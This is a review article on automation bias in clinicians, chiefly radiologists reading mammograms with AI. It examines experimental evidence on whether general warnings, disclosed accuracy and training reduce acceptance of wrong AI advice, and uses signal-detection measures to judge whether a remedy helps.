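# Whether warnings, training and disclosed accuracy protect clinicians from wrong AI advice

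## Wrong AI advice and what is tried against it

A radiologist in a breast-screening programme reads a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, using AI software that scores parts of the image for suspicion of cancer and outlines those above a set threshold. The software outlines nothing, in effect marking the image as normal, but the image contains a cancer that most experienced readers would find on their own. The radiologist searches a little less thoroughly than she would have without the software, misses the cancer, and goes on to the next image.

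Her mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea from aviation research to the study of clinical software. Some of the cheapest remedies for hospitals are to tell clinicians that AI makes mistakes, tell them how often it does, or send them on a course. These remedies are based on the assumption that people who know an AI makes mistakes will be better at noticing them.

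The mistakes come in two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the machine, as when the software outlines a harmless shadow and the radiologist calls a healthy woman back for more tests. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not point it out, as with the unmarked cancer. Writers on mammography sometimes define the two by outcome instead. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (AuntMinnie, 2023), a radiology news report, defines commission as diagnosing cancer in a normal image and omission as passing a cancer as normal. The two usages usually agree, but they can differ when software gives a verdict on every image. A radiologist who goes along with a wrong "benign" has made an omission error by outcome because she missed a cancer, but a commission error in the general sense because she acted on explicit wrong advice.

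Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject what an algorithm offers. Five radiology societies call this tendency algorithmic aversion in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. A remedy therefore has to help clinicians tell wrong output from right, rather than make them trust all of it less.

### What the advice looks like

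Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a human reader. The marks vary by product. One mammography system, described in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, puts diamonds on calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and circles on soft-tissue lesions, with a number for the level of risk. Traditionally, the radiologist first reads the image without the marks, then switches them on for a second look. Newer systems often show them from the start, which influences where the reader looks. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, radiologists reached a lesion sooner and looked at it longer when boxes were shown during the reading.

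A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. A doctor types in a patient's history, findings and test results, and the model returns a written answer with a likely diagnosis, some alternatives, reasons and perhaps a next test. Sometimes the answer includes a number. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, the advice consisted of a numerical risk estimate and a written "AI interpretation". Written advice can lead to both kinds of error, because it may support the wrong diagnosis or give a sensible list that omits the right one.

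Sánchez suggests that the form of the advice matters because it determines how much work it takes to check. A radiologist can check an outlined region by looking at it, but to check a diagnosis written in fluent prose, a doctor has to do much the same reasoning as she would have done to reach one herself. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis, and none of the studies in the review tested it directly. If it is right, it also applies to images the software leaves unmarked. To check that the software was right to mark nothing, a radiologist has to read the entire mammogram as if the software were not there, which is the work it was supposed to reduce.

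### Two experiments with mammogram readers

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience but, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, little previous experience of reading with AI. They used Lunit, a commercial product, which outlined every region that it scored at 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers knew the true state of each breast from pathology or three years of follow-up, and they deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and flagged healthy tissue in another 14, so 28 of the 60 outputs were errors. The study's abstract does not state what the researchers told the readers about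 Lunit's accuracy, or whether the readers knew that errors would be so common.

The AI missed 14 cancers. The median reader caught 71% of them (about ten) in the first round, without AI, and 39% (five or six) in the second, with AI. The software made these 14 errors itself, on real images.

Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort, but the drop is small compared with the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it, though this can't be determined from the published averages.

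Wrong marks did less harm than missing ones. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI flagged something, median specificity (the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears) rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these cases, a normal mammogram with three outlined regions, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked it for recall when they read it alone, but only two did when they saw the outlines. Perhaps a score of 35 out of 100 reassures a reader who was already worried about that spot.

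Another possible explanation is that readers drifted towards recalling fewer women overall, since they all did the AI round second. Such a drift would lower sensitivity and raise specificity at the same time. The eye-tracking counts somewhat against this, because gaze changed only on the cases where the AI was wrong, and a general drift should have affected other cases too. But with ten readers and a fixed order, the 32-point fall is better treated as strong evidence of an effect than as a precise estimate of its size.

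The earlier experiment used advice that the researchers had written themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which runs from 1 for a negative finding to 5 for probable cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI product, as Sánchez reports. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds for trusting the product. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

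| Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct advice, radiologists with five months of mammography experience did about as well as colleagues with eleven years. Experience made a visible difference only when the advice was wrong, and even then the most experienced group got fewer than half the cases right. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow wrong advice that put an image in a more suspicious category than it deserved. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that they rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and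 their own skill at two. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this lack of confidence may have made them easier to mislead.

The fall from 80% to 20% in Dratsch and colleagues' study and the fall from 71% to 39% in Taib and colleagues' study measure different things. Taib and colleagues compared readers with themselves working alone. Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided round, so they compared cases with right advice against cases with wrong advice. Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions helped readers, and part could exist because the 12 cases with wrong advice were harder. Their figures also count as errors any ratings that matched neither the truth nor the suggestion.

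The experiments had different results for commission errors. Dratsch's inexperienced readers followed false alarms, but the NHS readers mostly did not. This might be because the NHS readers had far more experience, or because they saw outlines they could inspect, while Dratsch's readers saw a finished category with a heat map they could switch on and off.

Neither result shows how often this happens in a clinic. No patient depended on the readings, and the error rates, 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch's main set and 47% of the outputs in Taib's, are far above those of systems in clinical use. Two thirds of the women in Taib's set had cancer, whereas standard reading in ordinary screening finds about five cancers per thousand women. These differences could bias the results in either direction. Fewer errors give readers fewer chances to be misled, but readers who rarely see the software make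 a mistake also have less reason to keep looking. Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist, worries about the second possibility. In an editorial on the 2026 study, quoted by Hall, she writes that radiologists used to an AI that performs well may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

### The remedies

Both studies were published with editorials that recommended training or greater awareness among radiologists, although neither experiment had tested such measures. Current proposals can be reduced to five.

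A general warning is a statement that AI can be wrong or biased, without details of how often or in which cases. Disclosed accuracy is an overall performance figure given to the user, such as the AI's percentage of correct outputs. A case-level reliability rating indicates how likely a single output is to be right. Dratsch proposed a similar measure, showing the probability of each output, in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. AI-literacy training is general teaching on how AI systems work, how they fail and how to evaluate their output. Failure-exposure training gives learners practice with an AI aid's actual errors before they use it. The Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues want something close to this, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They propose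 teaching the common ways in which AI fails through cases where reader and software disagree.

Hospitals have good reason to look for a remedy that lets them keep the software, because switching it off to protect radiologists from the occasional wrong output would also mean losing its benefits. According to Sánchez's review, in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

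Changing the software is slow, and much of it is outside the hospital's control. Taib and colleagues ask vendors to adjust their thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers without adding marks. These goals conflict, since the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the threshold, which produces more marks. More marks seem to slow reading. AuntMinnie gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, though some of the latter were presumably harder to read anyway. Clauser prefers regular local testing of each hospital's AI on a separate set of images that represents the hospital's own patients. This doesn't require changing the software, but somebody has to assemble the images, establish the right answers and repeat the testing.

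Warnings, accuracy figures, case-level ratings and training all leave the algorithm unchanged. A warning takes one sentence on a screen, and an accuracy figure usually exists already because the manufacturer had to test the product. Courses take up staff hours, but a hospital can buy a single course to cover all its departments and AI systems. Case-level ratings come closest to altering the product because the display has to show them, although detection software such as Lunit already computes a score for each region. Failure-exposure training is the most laborious teaching option because it requires a collection of known errors from the system in question.

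These remedies also help regulators by leaving a paper trail. An inspector can confirm that the instructions contain a warning and an accuracy figure, or that every radiologist has a certificate of attendance from the training. Finding out whether those radiologists catch a cancer that the AI missed requires an experiment like the one with the NHS readers. Sánchez similarly complains that a clinician can satisfy rules requiring human oversight of AI by countersigning a recommendation she has not examined.

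## What counts as protection

Judging a remedy takes two numbers. Wrong-advice acceptance (W) is the share of cases with incorrect AI advice in which the person follows it, and right-advice acceptance (C) is the same share for cases with correct advice. A drop in W is not enough to show that a remedy works, because W would also drop if clinicians ignored the software altogether.

In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, C is the share of correct ratings when the advice was right. The share of wrong ratings when the advice was wrong is only an upper limit on W, because some of those ratings did not match the suggestion.

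Discrimination is the ability to tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, which is different from trusting all outputs more or less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to make this distinction and to act on it. Under this definition, accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and the same person can do both.

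Some common measures don't distinguish between rejecting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Both fall when people become more suspicious, even if the advice they reject is right.

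### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes/no decisions on noisy evidence. Suppose a clinician checks each piece of advice against the image and the patient's history and judges how sound it looks. Correct advice looks sounder on average, but some of it looks odd because the patient is unusual, and some wrong advice looks convincing. Plotted by how sound the advice looks, her judgments over many cases form two overlapping bell curves, with the one for correct advice further to the right. She sets a threshold and accepts any advice above it. C is the share of the correct-advice curve above the threshold, and W is the share of the wrong-advice curve above it.

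Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is negative for someone who accepts advice readily and positive for someone who tends to reject it. If the curves are equally wide, both numbers follow from C and W:

d′ = z(C) − z(W)

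c = −½ [z(C) + z(W)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for anyone whose job is to catch an AI's errors. In their version, sensitivity is how well a person detects errors and response bias is how readily she reports one on given evidence. (The experiments on CAD warnings also report d′ and c, but for telling cancer from healthy tissue, which is a different skill from telling good marks from bad.)

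A remedy that makes a clinician distrust all advice raises her threshold for accepting it. She accepts less wrong advice but also less correct advice, and d′, which measures her ability to tell the two apart, stays the same. A remedy that improves this ability raises d′, so she can reject more wrong advice without accepting less correct advice, though it may take time.

Clinicians can't tell from a general warning which AI outputs are wrong, so the warning would probably mostly change how readily they accept the advice. It could still help them distinguish correct advice from wrong advice if it makes them look harder at the image before deciding.

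### When more suspicion pays off

For a yes/no decision, in which rejecting the advice means choosing the opposite, the clinician's accuracy depends on C, W and the AI's error rate, e:

accuracy = (1 − e)C + e(1 − W)

The first term covers cases where the AI is right and the clinician follows it, and the second covers cases where it is wrong and she doesn't.

Suppose a warning cuts the acceptance of wrong advice (W) from 40% to 20% and lowers C from 95% to 93%. Halving W sounds like a clear success.

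| AI's error rate | Accuracy without the warning | Accuracy with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.25% | 92.35% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 86.5% |

At a 5% error rate, 1,000 cases include 50 with wrong advice and 950 with correct advice. The warning prevents 10 mistakes among the 50 and causes 19 among the 950. At a 50% error rate, it prevents 100 mistakes and causes 10.

The break-even point follows from the formula. If a remedy lowers W by ΔW and C by ΔC, it adds e × ΔW to accuracy and takes away (1 − e) × ΔC. It raises accuracy only if

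ΔW / ΔC > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is 19 when the AI's error rate is 5% and 1 when it is 50%. In the example, W falls by 20 points and C by 2, a ratio of 10, so the warning helps only if the AI is wrong in more than 1 in 11 cases.

By the formulas above, this warning improves discrimination, raising d′ from 1.90 to 2.32. But it also moves c from −0.70 to −0.32, and that shift lowers accuracy at the 5% error rate. If d′ had risen by the same amount and c had not changed, W would have fallen to 32%, C would have risen to 97%, and accuracy at that error rate would have risen to 95.4%. If the warning had changed only c, reducing W to 20% would have lowered C to about 85%, and accuracy would have been 85.2%. Better discrimination therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions if it comes with much more suspicion.

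The formula assumes that rejecting correct advice leads to a wrong answer and that rejecting wrong advice leads to a right one. This holds when there are only two options, as in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), where students and members of the public chose between a recommended vehicle and a single alternative for a mission. Medical decisions can involve more than two options. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may still reach a right answer if several treatments would do, and a radiologist who rejects a wrong BI-RADS category may pick another wrong one. In such tasks, researchers have to score the final answers directly instead of working them out from C and W.

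The formula also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose one in 1,000 mammograms that the software leaves unmarked contains a cancer. A clinician who accepts the software's result in that case misses the cancer, while one who rejects it in any of the other 999 recalls a healthy woman. The break-even ratio is then 999, which hardly any remedy could meet. If a hospital considers a missed cancer as bad as 100 needless recalls, the ratio drops to about 10. A remedy that lowers overall accuracy can therefore still be worthwhile, but someone has to state how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer, and count the extra recalls.

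### Cases of disagreement

C and W include cases in which the clinician would have given the AI's answer anyway. To isolate the influence of the advice, some researchers count only cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), for example, measures how often people switch when they started out wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong.

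In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated similar figures from ten datasets with 1,229 people and over 41,000 decisions. Four were medical, with dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists looking for bowel lesions. In the others, people judged such things as hotel reviews, news headlines and deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong.

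Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so these people could barely tell good advice from bad and mostly stuck with their own answer. That is the opposite of the deference in the mammography experiments. One possible reason is that in some datasets, including the one on deepfakes, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much each of the same two failings lowers people's scores. They first calculate the best score an ideal decision-maker could get by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's in each case. They then calculate the best score if the ideal decision-maker had to accept the AI's answer as often as the participants did when the two answers differed. The difference between these scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much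 or too little. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from accepting the AI's answer in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues suggest that disclosing an AI's accuracy could help people who misjudge how often it is right. People who know the figure and still rely on the AI in the wrong cases need something else, such as a stronger incentive to examine the evidence or a better display.

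### What each comparison can show

The most direct test gives all the clinicians the same cases and advice but gives only some of the clinicians the remedy. If the researchers report both C and W, a hospital that already uses the software can work out how the remedy would affect its clinicians' results. The test doesn't show whether those clinicians would do better without AI.

To judge whether a remedy protects clinicians from wrong AI advice, researchers need to know how people perform unaided. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which 85 participants classified images of tissue samples with advice from a biased AI and 84 did so without it. On the ten samples used to measure the AI's influence, the assisted group made 2.21 errors on average and the unaided group made 0.69. The AI's advice therefore accounts for about 15 percentage points of the assisted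 group's 22% error rate, since people got about 7% of these samples wrong by themselves. A remedy that brought the assisted group down to 7% would have undone the harm, and any further gain would have to come from making people better at the task. Researchers also need to measure unaided accuracy on cases where the AI is right, because a warning that pushes clinicians down to that level removes the benefit the hospital bought the software for.

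Some experiments, including those on CAD warnings, compare a warning with praise of the AI. A difference between the groups could mean that the warning made people more careful, that the praise made them less careful, or both. A hospital that doesn't plan to praise its software therefore learns little from the size of the difference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* avoids this problem by including a group that got no accuracy figure. Of the other two groups, one learned that the AI was 20% wrong and the other that it was 80% correct. The researchers also reported errors on the samples where the AI was right, so readers can check whether the warning led to more mistakes on them.

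Other researchers give everyone the same preparation and vary whether the advice contains errors. A trial in Lahore did this with physicians who had all received AI-literacy training. This design measures how much harm wrong advice does to trained people, but it can't show whether the training reduced that harm, because there was no untrained group. Sánchez treats trials that lack the comparison group needed for an inference only as a source of hypotheses.

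These comparisons cannot establish a net benefit if the researchers report only the cases with wrong advice. A clinician who rejected every output would have a perfect W of zero, but if the AI were wrong 5% of the time, she would be right in only 5% of yes/no cases.

Berger and colleagues' data contain a less extreme example. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. They simulated this procedure by combining the recorded answers of people who had worked unaided. Compared with ordinary advice, the procedure was 11.9 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. Because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, the procedure was about 4.5 points more accurate overall, so a comparison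 limited to the wrong-advice cases would have favored the less accurate method.

### Why experiments contain so many errors

An accurate AI rarely gives wrong advice, so researchers usually include more errors than the system would make in a clinic, as in both mammography experiments. Otherwise, to show each reader 20 wrong outputs from a system with a 5% error rate, they would need 400 cases per reader.

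Testing warnings with error-prone aids makes suspicion look better than it is. In the worked example, a warning that only made clinicians more suspicious, without helping them tell right advice from wrong, would cut accuracy by eight points at a 5% error rate but raise it from 77.5% to 82.7% at a 50% error rate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that an automated aid may be worse than none if its reliability is below 70–75%. The suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study were at the bottom of that range, and the outputs in Taib and colleagues' study were well below it. Distrusting all the advice from an aid that unreliable is sensible.

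Readers can partly correct for this by taking C and W from an experiment and putting a realistic error rate into the formula. But C and W themselves depend on how often the AI is wrong. Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people an aid that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions, with feedback after each one. The less reliable aid led people to reject more correct advice, and the more reliable one was associated with accepting more wrong advice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same danger in clinics, where people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

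Errors may also be harder to notice when they are rare, whatever people think of the AI. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets when only 10% of the images contained one. Pooling more people's judgments made the misses more frequent, because everyone was biased in the same direction. The targets were things in images, not mistakes by an AI, so applying the result to wrong advice is a guess, though a plausible one.

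According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. A clinician with a very good system may therefore accept too many of its few errors and still reject too much of its correct advice. A value of W measured in an experiment where half the outputs are wrong probably understates how often she would follow a wrong output in daily work. A warning could affect her more than it did in the experiment, because she has more misplaced trust to lose, or less, because seeing the software get case after case right gives her good reason to forget the warning.

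## Warnings that AI can be wrong

In most experiments, people read a general warning once, before their first case. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* cites studies from other settings in which similar warnings led people to search more widely when a search engine's results were biased, and protected their memories from misinformation. Few experiments have tested whether warnings protect people from wrong AI advice, and most of the participants had no medical training.

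### A mild warning and a strong one

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments in which people searched mammograms with the help of CAD. Each experiment had 40 participants, recruited from the University of Warwick's participant pool. None had any training in reading mammograms, so the researchers made the task easier than a radiologist's. They pasted masses (lumps, some cancerous and some benign) into images of healthy breasts, where anyone who looked straight at them could see them. They used only a few example masses, which they taught participants to recognise beforehand.

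The CAD marks were red boxes that appeared together with the image. When an image contained a mass, the box was around it 60% of the time, in the wrong place 20% and missing 20%. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box. Half the images in the first two experiments contained a mass, so the marking was wrong on about a third of the images in those experiments.

In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly helped people to find cancers. The other half read, in bold red type, that the boxes were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly, and the last page of the instructions repeated this warning. The warning made no detectable difference. In both groups, people missed more masses when the box was in the wrong place and raised more false alarms when a box appeared on a healthy image.

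Kunar and Watson then wrote a much stronger message. It told the warned group that people can rely on the boxes and fail to search the mammogram properly, and that the boxes were often incorrect. It ended, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them." The comparison group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were, and was told to use them.

This time the groups differed. Warned participants missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (d = 0.69) and raised fewer false alarms when a box appeared on a healthy image (d = 0.72). This d is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and is unrelated to d′. An effect of 0.7 is fairly large by convention, but the evidence for each result is thin. Kunar and Watson calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if there is a real difference than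 if there is none. The factors were only 1.9 for misses and 2.3 for false alarms. The evidence was much stronger (a factor of 36) for a difference in d′, which here combines misses and false alarms into one measure of how well people told cancer from healthy tissue when the box was wrong.

The warned participants did not miss more cancers when the box was right. Kunar and Watson conclude that a strong warning keeps the benefits of CAD while reducing its harms. That may be true of their task but is doubtful for radiology. A red box attracts the eye even when people try to ignore it, and anyone who looked at one of these pasted cancers would probably recognise it. A radiologist also has to decide whether the marked area is a cancer, which is often the hard part. If she has learned to distrust the marks, she might look at a correct one and dismiss it.

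The strong warning also made no measurable difference to how often participants found cancers in images that had no box. Missing these cancers is an omission error, the kind that most harmed the performance of NHS readers in Taib and colleagues' study. Each of Kunar and Watson's participants saw only 20 such images, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to expect one.

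The third experiment used the same strong messages, but only 10% of the images contained cancer, and each person viewed 1,000 images. The warned group again raised fewer false alarms on wrongly marked healthy images (d = 0.96), and this time the evidence was stronger (Bayes factor = 8.7). The number of missed cancers did not differ significantly between the groups.

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. They stop searching sooner and want more evidence before reporting one. Kunar and Watson suggest that a warning about CAD is too weak to overcome this. If so, a warning would probably help even less in screening, where cancers are about 20 times rarer than in their experiment.

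The warning may also have prevented some misses that the groups were too small to reveal. With about 20 people in each group, a simple comparison reliably detects only differences of around 0.9 standard deviations or more. The design also partly explains the fall in false alarms. Because so few images contained a cancer, 245 of the 305 boxes in the third experiment were wrong, and ignoring the boxes on healthy images avoided false alarms.

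### An order and its opposite

Kunar and Watson's first message did not work, but the strong message in their second experiment did. Unlike the first, the strong message warned that the boxes were often wrong, explained how people make mistakes and told people to ignore the boxes. The second experiment also left out the benign masses. Any of these changes could explain the different results.

The comparison group was told to do the opposite, and no group read a neutral description of CAD. The experiment therefore also can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the praise for CAD.

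Comparing a warning with praise has some merit. Kunar and Watson expect companies to market CAD mostly on its benefits, so a radiologist may have heard something close to the positive message before she sees the software. A warning might undo the effect of that marketing.

Participants could follow an order to ignore every box without being able to tell right boxes from wrong ones, but they followed it only partly. Even the warned group made more mistakes when the boxes were wrong, which Kunar and Watson attribute to the way bright marks capture attention.

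The researchers had expected people who knew that CAD was fallible to search the image more thoroughly, but there was no sign of this in the participants' response times. In the second experiment, the warned group averaged 1.6 seconds per image and the comparison group 1.7 seconds. These averages could hide a longer search on a few images, but warned participants seem more likely to have given the boxes less weight than to have looked harder at everything else.

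### The same warning with two results

Vicente and Matute avoided the problem of competing orders. In their simplified medical diagnosis task, participants saw images of "tissue" containing dark and light cells. They classified each sample as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to which colour was in the majority. For half of the participants a dark majority meant disease, and the reverse was true for the other half. They first practised with feedback until they could apply the rule.

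They then classified 60 samples, each labelled with the AI's recommendation. The AI was wrong on ten of them. Its errors were systematic. In the second and third experiments, it gave the wrong answer whenever a sample had 60% dark cells and 40% light ones, and the right answer for every other mixture. The researchers kept these samples out of the first ten so that people would not start with a bad impression of the AI. Finally, everyone classified another 25 samples without AI, which showed whether they had adopted its error.

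Vicente and Matute tested accuracy figures in their first experiment and a general warning in their second and third. Both groups with AI read that AI systems can help reduce human error. The warned group also read that these systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The warning included no instruction and no error rate. This is a much cleaner comparison than Kunar and Watson's, because the caveat was the only difference in what the groups read about AI.

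The researchers recruited members of the public for both experiments through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. The second experiment had 198 participants and the third had 243. One group in the third experiment read the warning but had no help from the AI.

| Experiment and group | Errors on 60/40 samples while the AI gave wrong advice | Errors on 60/40 samples afterwards, without AI |
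|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, warned | 15–19% | 13–14% |
| Experiment 2, not warned | 24–35% | 24–31% |
| Experiment 3, warned | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The ranges for Experiment 2 cover two subgroups, because the wrong advice was "positive" for some participants and "negative" for others. The never-assisted group received no wrong advice in the first phase, so its 4% is the unaided error rate on the same samples. Because there were only two possible answers, the middle column also gives the wrong-advice acceptance (W) for the groups that had AI.

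In Experiment 2, the warning reduced W from about 30% to 17%, averaged over the subgroups. In Experiment 3, participants who saw the same warning followed wrong advice almost as often as those who didn't. This is surprising because the task, the AI's errors and the recruitment platform were the same. One difference was that the screens in Experiment 3 announced whether the AI was on or off, to accommodate the group that worked alone. This may have made the AI more prominent than the warning, but chance is an equally good explanation.

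The two results conflict less than they appear to. A rough pooled estimate, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is a reduction in W of about nine percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). That benefit would be modest. In Experiment 3, errors on these samples were 31 points higher in the unwarned group with AI than in the group that worked alone, so a nine-point reduction would remove less than a third of the harm.

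The results of Experiment 2 also suggest that a warning might mostly prevent false alarms, as it did in Kunar and Watson's third experiment, and do little to prevent missed disease. When the AI wrongly reported disease, warned participants made errors on 15% of the samples and unwarned participants on 35%. When it wrongly reported no disease, warned participants made errors on 19% and unwarned participants on 24%, a difference that was not significant. But Vicente and Matute had not planned this comparison, and they found no evidence in Experiment 3 that the type of error mattered.

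### What suspicion cost

The warning did not make people noticeably more likely to reject correct advice. In both experiments, participants answered correctly in about 98% or 99% of the cases where the AI was right, whether or not they had read the warning.

The task could hardly have shown a large downside, however, because people barely needed the AI. In Experiment 3, participants who worked alone got about 97% of the first 60 samples right, compared with about 94% for both groups with AI. Someone who ignored every recommendation and judged the cells for themselves would have done better than the typical participant with AI.

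The AI helped only on the samples with 40% dark cells. People working alone misclassified 13% of these samples, while those with AI misclassified 5% if they had been warned and 3% if they had not. The warning could have slightly reduced the AI's benefit, but in Experiment 2 there was no consistent difference on the same samples.

Vicente and Matute defend using an easy task. They argue that employers often introduce AI to save time or staff, even where people would do better alone, and that people may follow advice they doubt to avoid blame for contradicting it. These are good reasons to study whether AI can mislead people on easy decisions, but they don't help a hospital predict what a warning would do in mammography, where the software finds cancers that the radiologist would have missed. If the warning led her to reject correct advice, a patient's cancer could go undiagnosed.

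Vicente and Matute acknowledge that warnings can make people too distrustful. They cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. The warning affected their trust more than the model performance they could see.

### The claim of a lasting benefit

Vicente and Matute put more emphasis on the results from after the AI was switched off. People who have worked with a biased AI sometimes keep making its errors on their own. In Experiment 3, the unwarned group did so on 24% of the relevant samples, while the warned group made errors on 15% and the never-assisted group on 6%. The researchers conclude that the warning made people less likely to reproduce the AI's errors, because only the unwarned group differed significantly from the never-assisted group.

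That conclusion doesn't follow. Testing whether a warning works requires comparing warned people with unwarned people, and in this phase those two groups did not differ significantly. By the same logic, one could argue that the warning did nothing. The warned group's error rate was exactly halfway between the other two groups' rates, nine points from each.

The lack of a significant difference between the warned and never-assisted groups is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The test gave a t value of 2.08, which would have been significant (p of about 0.04) if it had been the only comparison. The researchers corrected for the many possible comparisons among three groups and three blocks of trials, which raised the p-value to 0.485. This correction sensibly guards against false discoveries, but the corrected result doesn't show that the two groups performed alike.

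A lasting benefit from warnings remains plausible. In Experiment 2, warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones across the AI-assisted and unaided phases combined, and the difference did not change significantly between phases. But when participants later judged samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer, warned participants leaned towards the AI's error in 59% of cases and unwarned ones in 66%, a difference that could be due to chance.

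### Warnings for radiologists

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to a general warning on clinicians. Its two linked studies recruited 92 radiologists, two thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. All were trained in the BI-RADS scale, but more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or other AI.

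Each radiologist rated both breasts in the same 15 examinations. The researchers told them that a real AI would help, but had written the suggestions themselves. Eight of the 30 suggestions (27%) were wrong, six by one BI-RADS category and two by two categories. The radiologists had to click a button to see a suggestion, which they did in 84% of the examinations.

One study tested explanations of the AI's suggestions. The other tried to change radiologists' attitudes to AI with a short video before the task. One group saw experts in medical AI describe its potential, a second saw them describe its pitfalls and limitations, and a third saw both. A fourth group saw no video, providing a neutral comparison that Kunar and Watson's experiment lacked.

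The videos made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Across both studies, the radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The 28% is close to the figure in the experiment by Dratsch, who also worked on this research.

The groups also did not differ in how long they spent on each mammogram, which was 1.3 minutes on average. Time seems to have mattered, because radiologists were more accurate on the cases where they took longer than average. They took 89 seconds, ten more than usual, when they reached the right answer despite a wrong suggestion. Careful radiologists may be both slower and more accurate, and extra time may not help the others. Still, if a warning works by making people check more, there should be some sign of this in their reading times, and there was none for either these radiologists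 or Kunar and Watson's participants.

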